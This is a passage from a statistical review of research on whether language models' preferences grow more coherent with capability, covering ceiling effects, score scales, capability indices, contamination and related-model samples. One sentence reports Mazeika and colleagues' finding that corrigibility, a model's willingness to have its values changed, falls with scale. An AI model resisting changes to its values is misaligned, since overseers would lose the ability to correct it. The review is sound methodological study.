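| Trend rate, no reasoning | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Trend rate, reasoning | 76.8% | 70.0% | 66.3% |

Coherence rises with size, peaks at the middle size or falls, depending on the measure. The researchers emphasise strict monotonicity and argue that coherence does not track scale. They conjecture that distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, made Mini more coherent.

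The rise in within-ladder accuracy doesn't show that values become more coherent with scale. The researchers selected the ladders for having an order that GPT-5.5 could recognise, so this measure may mostly test whether a model can tell which description is better. But Mini's lead is also weak evidence against the claim, because it rests on three models, each presumably from a single training run. Without reasoning, Mini's 13-point lead over the standard model corresponds to only about four points per move.

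Reasoning had a more consistent effect. It raised strict monotonicity by 32.9 points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super also improved, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning partly makes up for limited capacity, since Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, gained most. Nano still gains most when the scores are converted to per-move rates, by about 12 points compared with about five for each of the other two sizes.

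Some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. The trend rate fell with reasoning in all six pairs, as we would expect if reasoning made models settle on one side. The AUC of the held-out predictions rose in all six pairs, but its margin over the shuffled baseline grew in only four. To separate flattening from real gains in coherence, researchers could report flat curves as their own category and calculate strict monotonicity only for the rest.

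The study also found that average strict monotonicity without reasoning varied widely by subject, from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would affect all subjects evenly, and that the training data are inconsistent on the low-scoring ones. But noise affects close calls most, and some subjects may contain more of them. The samples are also tiny, with three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion, another low-scoring subject.

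### Models crowded near the ceiling

Recent models often score so high on the standard coherence measures that little room remains for a trend with capability. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. Average held-out accuracy ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%.

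Accuracy varied more by subject than by model. It averaged 92.1% for policies and 98.6% for religions, a difference about three times the gap between the best and worst of the seven models. A different mix of subjects could therefore shift a model's score by more than the gap between models.

Sampling error also distorts correlations more when models differ only slightly. The standard deviation of the seven averages is 0.9 points. If each average came from 1,000 independent held-out pairs, sampling error alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, which would account for roughly 70% of the variance. A true correlation of 0.8 with capability would then show up as about 0.43. Zhou and Ackerman used held-out accuracy only to check that their utilities were good enough for a later experiment. An accuracy of 94% is reassuring for that purpose, but the seven averages would be a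 poor basis for a trend line.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found an even tighter ceiling when they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Every model scored 1.000 for monotonicity, which required it to favour a portfolio with higher returns and lower risk. Transitivity ranged from 0.957 to 1.000 among the seven open-weight models. The transitivity test had only 180 triples, so these models differed by at most about eight triples. One proprietary model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored lower, at 0.857.

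Models with these near-perfect scores differ greatly in how decisive they are. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly a difference in utility affects each model's choice. A one-unit advantage in utility raises the win probability from 50% to about 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and to about 81% for Gemma 4 31B. Llama was still slightly more transitive, at 0.994 compared with 0.968. The researchers read the open-weight models' answer probabilities directly, so a 51% leaning counted as a full preference and sampling noise could not create cycles.

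Harder comparisons would spread the scores out again. Portfolios described by two numbers are easy to rank, and so are most pairs of outcomes that differ greatly in importance. Researchers could select closer pairs, but they would need to use the same pairs for every model, because a set chosen to be difficult for one model may be easy for another.

### Raw, logit and log scales

Another response to a ceiling is to stretch the scale near it. The logit of a score $s$ is $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches 100%. Researchers can also take the logarithm of the error rate, much as Mazeika and colleagues do with cycle probability. The table applies both to four invented models:

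| Model | Capability score | Held-out accuracy | Logit of accuracy | Base-10 log of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| B | 60 | 70% | 0.85 | −0.52 |
| C | 70 | 90% | 2.20 | −1.00 |
| D | 80 | 99% | 4.60 | −2.00 |

On the raw scale, progress slows at the end, with a gain of nine points after two gains of 20. On the other two scales, the last gain is the largest. The correlations with capability are 0.99, 0.97 and −0.95, so the relation looks strong and nearly linear on all three scales. Coherence rises whichever scale is used, but the choice of scale determines whether the rise appears to slow down or speed up.

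Stretching the scale also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 independent triples, the usual sampling range around a true cycle rate of 25% spans about 0.1 units on the log scale. Around a true rate of 1%, the range runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, which spans about 0.6 units. The points for the most coherent models are therefore the least certain, but they have the most influence on the slope because they sit at the end of the plot. If a model has no observed cycles, its rate has no logarithm, so the researcher must drop the model or substitute a small number, and the choice of number can change the fitted line.

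The choice of scale doesn't affect a rank correlation if the researcher transforms only the finished scores. Transforming before averaging can change the order of the models. Suppose one model has a cycle rate of 1% on easy triples and 19% on hard ones, while another has 8% on both. The second model has the lower average rate, 8% compared with 10%. But if we average the base-10 logarithms of the rates, the first model has the lower average, −1.36 compared with −1.10.

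The right scale depends on the purpose. For studying exploitable choices, the raw cycle rate is probably the right choice, because a money pump's profits depend on how often cycles occur. The logit is a natural choice for win probabilities, because equal steps on the logit scale multiply the odds by the same factor. It suits held-out accuracy less well, because guessing gives 50% accuracy, which leaves the lower half of the scale almost unused.

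### Why decisiveness caps accuracy

The limit that random answers put on held-out utility accuracy also applies when win probabilities vary between pairs. If $q_{ij}$ is the probability that the recorded winner of a pair is $i$, no set of predictions can have an expected accuracy above

$$\text{cap} = \text{average of } \max(q_{ij},\, 1-q_{ij})$$

When researchers record one answer per pair, the cap on accuracy equals the model's true average confidence. If a model picks its preferred option 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 55% of the time on the rest, the cap is 75%. Recording the majority answer from 20 samples per pair raises it to about 84%. More decisive models have a higher cap, so accuracy and average confidence will tend to rise together.

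Researchers can estimate the cap by splitting each pair's repeated answers into two halves and checking how often the same option wins in both. If the winners match for 75% of pairs, even perfect utilities could be expected to predict at most about 85% of the winners in either half. An accuracy of 80%, which on its own might look like evidence of a loose ranking, would then be close to the best possible result.

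A continuous measure can also avoid the cut-off at one half. Log loss is higher when a prediction gave less probability to the answer that occurred, and subtracting the lowest loss possible for that pair gives the excess loss. Predicting 95% for an option that wins 55% of the time gives an excess loss of 0.69, while predicting 51% for one that wins 49% of the time gives 0.0008. The accuracy rule of Mazeika and colleagues instead counts the first prediction as correct and the second as wrong.

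This measure has a floor too. With 20 answers, the observed share differs by chance from the true probability. This adds about 0.025 to the excess loss of a typical uncertain pair and much less to that of a one-sided pair, so indecisive models would still look somewhat worse than decisive ones with equally good rankings. Researchers can estimate this penalty and subtract it.

### Fitting noise in expected-utility loss

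The expected-utility loss uses estimated utilities. If it is the average absolute gap between each gamble's utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, estimation error will keep it above zero even for a model that values every gamble at exactly its expected utility.

For an even gamble between outcomes $a$ and $b$, let each fitted utility have an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation $s$. The error in the gap is then

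$$e_{\text{gamble}} - \tfrac{1}{2}e_a - \tfrac{1}{2}e_b$$

Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}}\;s \approx 1.22s$, and its average absolute size is about $0.98s$, so the loss is about as large as a typical error in a single utility. If two models valued gambles perfectly but their utilities had errors of 0.05 and 0.20, their losses would be about the same as those errors. When every model's utilities have the same overall spread, noisier choices generally mean larger errors, so expected-utility loss could fall with capability simply because capable models answer more consistently.

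Leaving the utilities on the scale of the choice noise can create the opposite problem. An indecisive model's utilities then bunch together, so all the gaps are small, and a model that chose at random and whose fitted utilities were all near zero would appear to value gambles almost perfectly. To separate these effects from a real failure to value gambles consistently, researchers could simulate, for each model, a chooser that is equally decisive and obeys the expected utility property exactly. They would fit the simulated answers in the same way and subtract the chooser's loss from the model's.

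## Choosing the measure of capability

The main coherence plot in *Utility Engineering* is titled "Coherent Preferences Emerge With Scale", but its horizontal axis shows MMLU accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues also write that corrigibility, a model's willingness to have its values changed, falls "as model size increases", but they plot it against MMLU accuracy.

A developer can raise a small model's MMLU score by training it on better text, without making it larger. The model's coherence should then rise too if coherence depends on capability, but not if it depends on size.

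### Five meanings of "scale"

Scale most simply means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Mazeika and colleagues list 21 of the models they studied in order of MMLU accuracy, and Llama 2 13B ranks below the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Among the 18 listed models with public parameter counts, the rank correlation between size and MMLU accuracy is 0.89, so the two orders mostly agree. The two Llama 2 models, which are older than most of the others, account for about two thirds of the disagreement.

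Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use the standard estimate

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

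Models trained with equal compute can differ in capability. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite being trained with less compute, because its developers used more text and filtered it better. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, although their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. At the central rate, a 2025 model would need less than 1% of the compute of an equally capable 2022 model. Compute also can't be used to compare many of the models of most interest, because their developers don't publish the figures.

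Pre-training loss avoids some of these problems. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models with the same loss performed equally well on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. But all those models used the same body of text, the same architecture and the same way of splitting text into tokens. Developers make different choices about all three, so the losses of models from different developers are not directly comparable.

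That leaves scores on a single benchmark and composite indices, which combine several. Ho and colleagues built an index by fitting a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability. Because all models and benchmarks share one scale, researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these capability values as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

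### Saturation and restricted range

MMLU no longer separates the strongest models. The axis in Mazeika and colleagues' coherence plots already ended near 90%, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the testing company's current index, and MMLU isn't one of them. Epoch AI's current index doesn't use it either. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, in September 2026 because it was saturated too.

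Saturation can make coherence seem to accelerate as accuracy rises. Suppose five models have capabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their accuracies follow the logistic curve above with $\alpha_b = 1$ and $D_b = 0$. They score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. If their coherence scores rise by five points at every step, a plot of coherence against accuracy is nearly eight times as steep between the last two models as between the first two, only because the gaps in accuracy shrink.

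Researchers who study only leading models face a second problem, because a narrow range of capability weakens the correlation. Let $r$ be the correlation in a wide sample, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of capability in a narrower sample divided by that in the wide one. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the narrower sample is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

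Mazeika and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.756 between capability and held-out utility accuracy. Halving the spread of capability would reduce the correlation to 0.50, and cutting the spread to a quarter would reduce it to 0.28. A study needs about 11 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the original correlation at the 5% significance level. It needs about 100 to detect a correlation of 0.28, which is more leading models than anyone is likely to have.

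Conversely, the same formula implies that adding a few old, weak models raises the correlation. Epoch AI warns of this effect in correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If one study finds a higher correlation than another, the difference may therefore reflect the choice of models more than coherence. Slopes are easier to compare, provided both studies use the same scales.

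### Measurement error

A benchmark score is an imperfect measure of capability, just as a coherence score is an imperfect measure of coherence. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences between them. If the errors on the two axes are independent of each other and of the true values, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

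where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the capability and coherence scores. This shrinkage is called attenuation. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.72, and even a perfect one appears as only 0.8. The slope of the regression line shrinks too, but only because of error in the capability score, so a true slope of 0.625 would appear as 0.5.

Researchers sometimes estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.8, the reported correlation of 0.756 for held-out utility accuracy would become 0.945. The −0.874 for expected-utility loss would become −1.09, which is impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1. Either the two scores are more reliable than that, or the sample exaggerated the correlation by chance, or the errors in the two scores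 are related, which can strengthen a correlation instead of weakening it.

MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so sampling error gives a model that gets 70% right a standard error of less than half a point. The choice of prompt and other details of the test setup can shift scores much more. Suppose these details add error with a standard deviation of one point. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the reliability is 99%, but if they are all leading models and that standard deviation is one point, the reliability is only 50%. A narrow range of capability therefore weakens the correlation directly, as the formula for restricted range describes, and also by lowering reliability.

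A single benchmark also measures skills that have little to do with general capability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. If we treat what is specific to each benchmark as error, this suggests a reliability of roughly 0.73 for a typical benchmark and 0.96 for an average of ten. Ho and colleagues offer some direct evidence that combining benchmarks helps. They used their capability scores to predict how long a task each model can complete, measured in human working time. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

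### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions from the benchmark, which lets the model memorise answers. MMLU is particularly prone to this because its questions came from freely available sources and have been online for years. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists contamination among several reasons a benchmark score can differ from the capability it is meant to measure.

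Contamination distorts the correlation only if it varies between models. Suppose every model has memorised 20% of the questions. A model that would otherwise get 50% right scores 60%, and one that would get 90% right scores 92%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32, so a regression of coherence on score has a 25% steeper slope, but the correlation stays the same because the new scores are a linear function of the old ones.

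If only one weak model has memorised the answers, its capability score is ten points too high with no matching gain in coherence, and the trend will usually look weaker. If memorisation is more common in newer models, it inflates the scores at the top of the range. It may also strengthen the correlation if newer models are more coherent for some unrelated reason. Private test questions reduce the problem, and Artificial Analysis gave them more weight in its September update.

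Developers can also influence a leaderboard without leaking any questions. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The study by Wang and colleagues takes two of its capability measures from this leaderboard.

### Skill at answering with a letter

MMLU and the preference prompt in *Utility Engineering* both require a letter as the answer. A model that has trouble matching letters to options, or replying with a letter at all, will therefore do badly on both, regardless of its knowledge or values. Psychologists call this shared method variance.

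The effect can be large. Let $G$ be general ability, $F$ skill at the answer format and $E$ random noise, all independent and with a variance of 1. Suppose the capability proxy is $X = G + F$ and the coherence score is $Y = F + E$, so general ability has no effect on coherence. The only thing the two scores share is $F$, which gives

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X)\operatorname{Var}(Y)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.5$$

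A researcher who plotted these scores would see a clear upward trend and might conclude that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Adding more models would make the estimated correlation more precise but would not bring it closer to zero. Asking more preference questions would raise the correlation further if it reduced $E$. Halving the noise variance, for example, raises it to 0.58.

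If format skill accounts for a share $p_x$ of the variance in the capability proxy and $p_y$ of the variance in coherence, it alone produces a correlation of $\sqrt{p_x p_y}$. The worked example assumes that both shares are one half, which gives 0.5. Shares of one quarter would give only 0.25, and matching the reported 0.756 would take shares of about three quarters. That seems too high across the full range of models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Nearly all capable models can answer with a letter, so differences in this skill should be concentrated among the weakest models, where they could still lower the left end of the fitted line. Training on a benchmark's format could create similar differences between models of equal ability.

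Researchers can partly control for skill at handling lettered answer choices by replacing MMLU with a capability test that doesn't use them. If that skill produces the correlation with preference coherence, the correlation should weaken.

### Twenty models that had to do the task

Wang and colleagues tried several other axes in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Their 20 models came from 10 providers and, unlike those of Mazeika and colleagues, had to act on their choices by answering the chosen Quora question or starting the chosen GDPval task. They cut off the GDPval work after 300 tokens, without telling the models beforehand. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their results as revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences in *Utility Engineering*. Real choices are informative in experiments with people because choosing one option means giving something up, but it is less clear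 that a model gives anything up by doing one task instead of another.

The Quora set had 20 questions in each of ten categories. Nine categories held real questions, and the tenth held synthetic ones modelled on what language models write when they can choose any topic. Each question was compared only with the questions that had the same number in the other categories, so each model's 900 pairs formed 2,400 triples. The GDPval set had 20 tasks from each of nine sectors, with 720 pairs and 1,680 triples.

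For capability, the researchers used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because MMLU was saturated for many of their models. Scores ran from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This index gave the Quora correlations already mentioned, −0.67 for the log of cycle probability and 0.51 for preference strength. An appendix repeats the analysis with six other measures:

| Capability measure | Models | Quora cycles | Quora strength | GDPval cycles | GDPval strength |
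|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating | 20 | −0.70 | 0.76 | −0.48 | 0.58 |
| LMArena rating, adjusted for style | 20 | −0.74 | 0.81 | −0.55 | 0.58 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | 0.78 | −0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond accuracy | 15 | −0.82 | 0.84 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Release date | 20 | −0.69 | 0.62 | −0.41 | 0.53 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | 0.55 | −0.62 | 0.56 |

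Every correlation has the expected sign. On the Quora questions, they range from −0.64 to −0.82 for cycles and from 0.55 to 0.84 for strength, so the original index gave one of the weaker results. This analysis excluded no models for order bias, although excluding them had weakened the GDPval trend on the original index.

The LMArena results are the best evidence here against the letter-format explanation. LMArena ratings are based on people's votes for free-form replies, yet they still correlate with both measures of coherence on the Quora questions. Instruction following in general could still explain the correlation, because voters presumably prefer models that follow instructions, and the preference test also requires it.

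GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test and has the strongest correlations with Quora cycles and strength, as expected from shared method variance. But these correlations cover only 15 models, because Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond scores for the rest. The missing models include Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both had strong order bias on the Quora questions. Even if the models were fully independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPQA Diamond's correlation of −0.82 would be about −0.94 to −0.53, and the interval for the weakest correlation, −0.64, would be about −0.84 to −0.28. Wang and colleagues rightly decline to say which measure their results follow most closely. A fairer comparison would use the same 15 models for every measure.

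Release date predicts Quora cycles about as well as the Intelligence Index does, even though a date isn't a capability. Anything that changed steadily from older models to newer ones would give a similar result, such as better instruction-following, wider use of reasoning or heavier post-training.

### How independent are the indices?

The seven measures overlap heavily, so agreement across them provides less confirmation than agreement across seven independent measures would. Across these models, the rank correlation between the Intelligence Index and the other measures ranges from 0.75 for LMArena to 0.97 for GPQA Diamond and the Coding Index.

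We can work out how much room each replication had to fail. If coherence has a correlation of $a$ with one index, and that index has a correlation of $b$ with a second, then the correlation between coherence and the second index must lie within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The rank correlation between Quora cycles and the Intelligence Index is −0.65. The correlation with the Coding Index is −0.59, but because the two indices are strongly correlated, it had to fall between −0.82 and −0.45 and could not have contradicted the original finding. The correlation with LMArena is −0.63 and could have fallen anywhere between −0.99 and 0.02, so it is a much better test.

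Some of the overlap comes from shared tests. In the June 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 6% of the weight to GPQA, 24% to the coding tests Terminal-Bench and SciCode, and 20% to GDPval-AA, its own test built on GDPval tasks. Epoch AI's index now also includes GPQA Diamond and GDPval. If Wang and colleagues used scores from a similar version, the GDPval tasks contributed to both axes of the GDPval plots. A model that does these tasks well may be better at telling them apart, and so choose between them more consistently, without having more coherent preferences in general.

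The contents of an index also change. VentureBeat reported that an earlier overhaul of the Intelligence Index cut the top models' scores from 73 to 50 or below. A score therefore means little without a version number, and researchers who add new models to an old plot need to rescore all of them on one version. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its own index, and notes that the values aren't linearly related to benchmark accuracy. Replacing accuracy with this index can therefore change a Pearson correlation even if every model keeps its rank.

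Benchmarks would agree closely even if they shared no components. Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models, to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on a set of common benchmarks. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Epoch AI's more recent figures also point to a strong common factor. The median rank correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

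Kearns argues that in language models this factor largely reflects size, rather than a general capability analogous to general intelligence in people. The methods psychologists use to extract common factors don't account for parameter count, because people have none, so when researchers apply these methods to language models, the main factor absorbs the effect of size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, it fitted better than the standard factor model and no longer produced the dominant factor.

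If Kearns is right, swapping one index for another does little to separate capability from size, because both indices rise with size. The replications by Wang and colleagues rule out a quirk in how Artificial Analysis scores models, but they don't show whether coherence follows ability, size, release date or something else that improved along with them.

The remaining differences between indices aren't random either. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second pattern, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. An index that weights coding more heavily tends to favour models with this profile. Among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is eighth on the Intelligence Index and fourth on the Coding Index,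 while GPT-5.2 drops from joint fifth to ninth. Claude Opus 4.6 is third on both. When models from one developer share a profile, changing the index can move several points on the plot in the same direction.

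## Few developers and related models as data points

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation treat every point as an independent draw, but developers release language models in series that share training text, architecture and tuning recipes. They also often derive small models from larger ones. If one model is above the trend line for a reason unrelated to capability, others in its series will probably be above the line too. The plot may then contain less information than it would with the same number of independent points.

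### Counting the models in the best-known plot

Mazeika and colleagues write that they studied 23 models, but their appendix names 33, from seven developers. Alibaba's Qwen line supplies 14 and Meta's Llama line nine, together 23 of the 33. The rest are three models from OpenAI, three Gemma models from Google, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and one each from Anthropic and xAI.

The 23 models on the plots may be the 21 that the study lists in order of MMLU accuracy, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. This set matches the text's count of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. It includes eight Llama models, seven Qwen models and none from the Allen Institute.

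A confidence interval shows how much the count matters. The standard method converts the correlation $r$ into a quantity $z$ whose sampling error roughly follows a bell curve:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For the reported correlation of 0.756 between MMLU and held-out utility accuracy, $z$ is 0.987. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives the 95% interval:

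| Independent models | 95% interval for $r = 0.756$ |
|---|---|
| 33 | 0.56 to 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.32 to 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.01 to 0.96 |

The trend is clearly positive if all 23 models are independent, but with only seven independent models, the data would barely rule out a zero trend. The last row counts each developer as a single observation, which would be right only if a developer's models were copies of each other. It therefore illustrates a lower bound on the effective sample size, not an estimate of it.

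### How alike are the models?

Models from the same family write recognisably similar text. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They gave each model unfinished snippets of mathematics or code, sampled many continuations, and measured how often two models continued a snippet in the same way. From these similarities alone, they built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models that largely matched the known relationships. They also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they always tested these predictions on a family left out of the fit.

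Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger one, where sharing a base architecture added another eight. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers.

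Models from different developers can be related in ways that are not public. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Counting developers can therefore overstate how many independent sources a study has.

The evidence on families is mixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated with each other at about 0.65, but pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of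 the time on average.

When researchers use several models as judges, such overlap is very costly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

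which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. It would be wrong to apply the same discount to a coherence plot. An error that lowers every model's coherence score by three points moves the whole line down by three points and leaves its slope unchanged. Only errors that some models share and others don't can distort the slope. These studies also compare answers question by question, whereas the plot has one coherence score per model, so they are only indirect evidence about how far its points move together.

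### When relatedness matters for the slope

Economists use a formula associated with Brent Moulton to calculate how much groups of related observations add to the variance of a slope. For families of $m$ models each, the usual variance must be multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e$$

Here $\rho_x$ measures how similar models in the same family are in capability, and $\rho_e$ measures how similar their distances from the trend line are. Dividing the number of models by this factor gives the effective sample size. The table applies the formula to 24 invented models in six families of four:

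| Similarity in capability, $\rho_x$ | Similarity in errors, $\rho_e$ | Variance multiplied by | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.44 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 18 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 24 |

The effective sample size falls to the number of model families only if models in the same family have identical capability and identical errors. If each family covers the whole range of capability, a shared error doesn't make the slope less certain, because it raises or lowers the coherence scores of that family's weak and strong models together.

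The models in *Utility Engineering* are close to this favourable case. In the list of 21 models ranked by MMLU accuracy, Qwen models range from 1st to 18th and Llama models from 2nd to 20th. The value of $\rho_x$ calculated from these ranks is about −0.12, so a developer's models are slightly more spread out in capability than models picked at random. If each developer's models shared a constant error, the slope estimate would be at least as precise as with independent models, and the seven-model interval would be far too wide.

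Families can also differ in their slopes, which the formula leaves out. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines how eight Qwen and Llama models give in when users push back. As model size increased, one internal measure rose in a step in Qwen but gradually in Llama. If preference coherence behaves similarly, we would learn more about Llama by adding a tenth Llama model, but very little about other developers' models.

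Suppose four developers have slopes that average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is then 0.15, and the 95% interval for the average slope across developers is 0.12 to 1.08, however many models each developer has released. In the likely set of 23 models, only four developers supply more than one. The data may therefore be enough to establish a trend among these models but not to predict the trend for a new developer.

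### Pooled trends and trends within families

A trend across all models can differ completely from the trend within each family. The table shows two invented sets of coherence scores for the same nine models:

| Family | Capability | Coherence, case 1 | Coherence, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 55, 60 | 70, 70, 70 | 85, 90, 95 |
| B | 65, 70, 75 | 80, 80, 80 | 75, 80, 85 |
| C | 80, 85, 90 | 90, 90, 90 | 65, 70, 75 |

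In case 1, the correlation across all nine models is 0.95, yet coherence doesn't rise with capability within any family. Something that differs between developers, such as a tuning recipe, produces the whole trend. In case 2, the correlation is −0.71, yet coherence rises one point for each point of capability within every family. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The order of the models in *Utility Engineering* lets readers check whether case 1 could explain the paper's main result. About 10% of the variation in MMLU rank among the 21 listed models lies between developers. If coherence were the same for all of a developer's models, its correlation with MMLU rank could be at most $\sqrt{0.10}$, or 0.32. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 at the top raises this limit to 0.56, and treating Llama 2 and Llama 3 as separate families raises it to 0.66.

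All these limits are below the reported 0.756. The calculation uses ranks instead of accuracies and relies on a guess about which 23 models are on the plot. Still, it suggests that differences between developers can't produce the whole trend, and that coherence scores must rise with MMLU accuracy within at least some families. It doesn't show why they rise, since less noisy answers could raise scores within a family as easily as across families.

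Researchers can remove constant differences between developers by adding family effects to the regression:

$$y_{ig} = a_g + b\,x_{ig} + e_{ig}$$

Here $x_{ig}$ and $y_{ig}$ are the capability and coherence of model $i$ in family $g$, and each family has its own starting level $a_g$. The slope $b$ then depends only on comparisons within families, so developers with a single model on the plot, such as Anthropic and xAI, don't affect it. A mixed-effects model treats the starting levels as draws from a normal distribution, so comparisons between families affect the slope too. It can also let the slope vary between families.

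Comparisons within families can also be informative. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests how well models can still define rare words after heavy compression. To check a correlation with model size across families, it compares the smallest and largest models in each of six families. The larger model did as well or better at nearly every level of compression. If size made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six comparisons favouring the larger model.

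However, models in one family are not independent training runs. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* notes that its three Llama models share a parent, so their differences understate what separate runs might show. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had such similar internal representations of emotion that they looked like one model at two sizes. A smooth trend within a family may partly reflect this shared origin.

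### Leaving out and resampling families

A simple way to check whether a trend depends on one developer is to refit the line without each model family in turn. Wang and colleagues did this for tedium aversion, the tendency to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task is boring than when it is creative. Tedium aversion rose with capability, and the trend was weakest without the Gemini models ($r = 0.49$, $p = 0.05$). So no single family produced the whole trend, although that p-value appears to be calculated as if the remaining models were independent.

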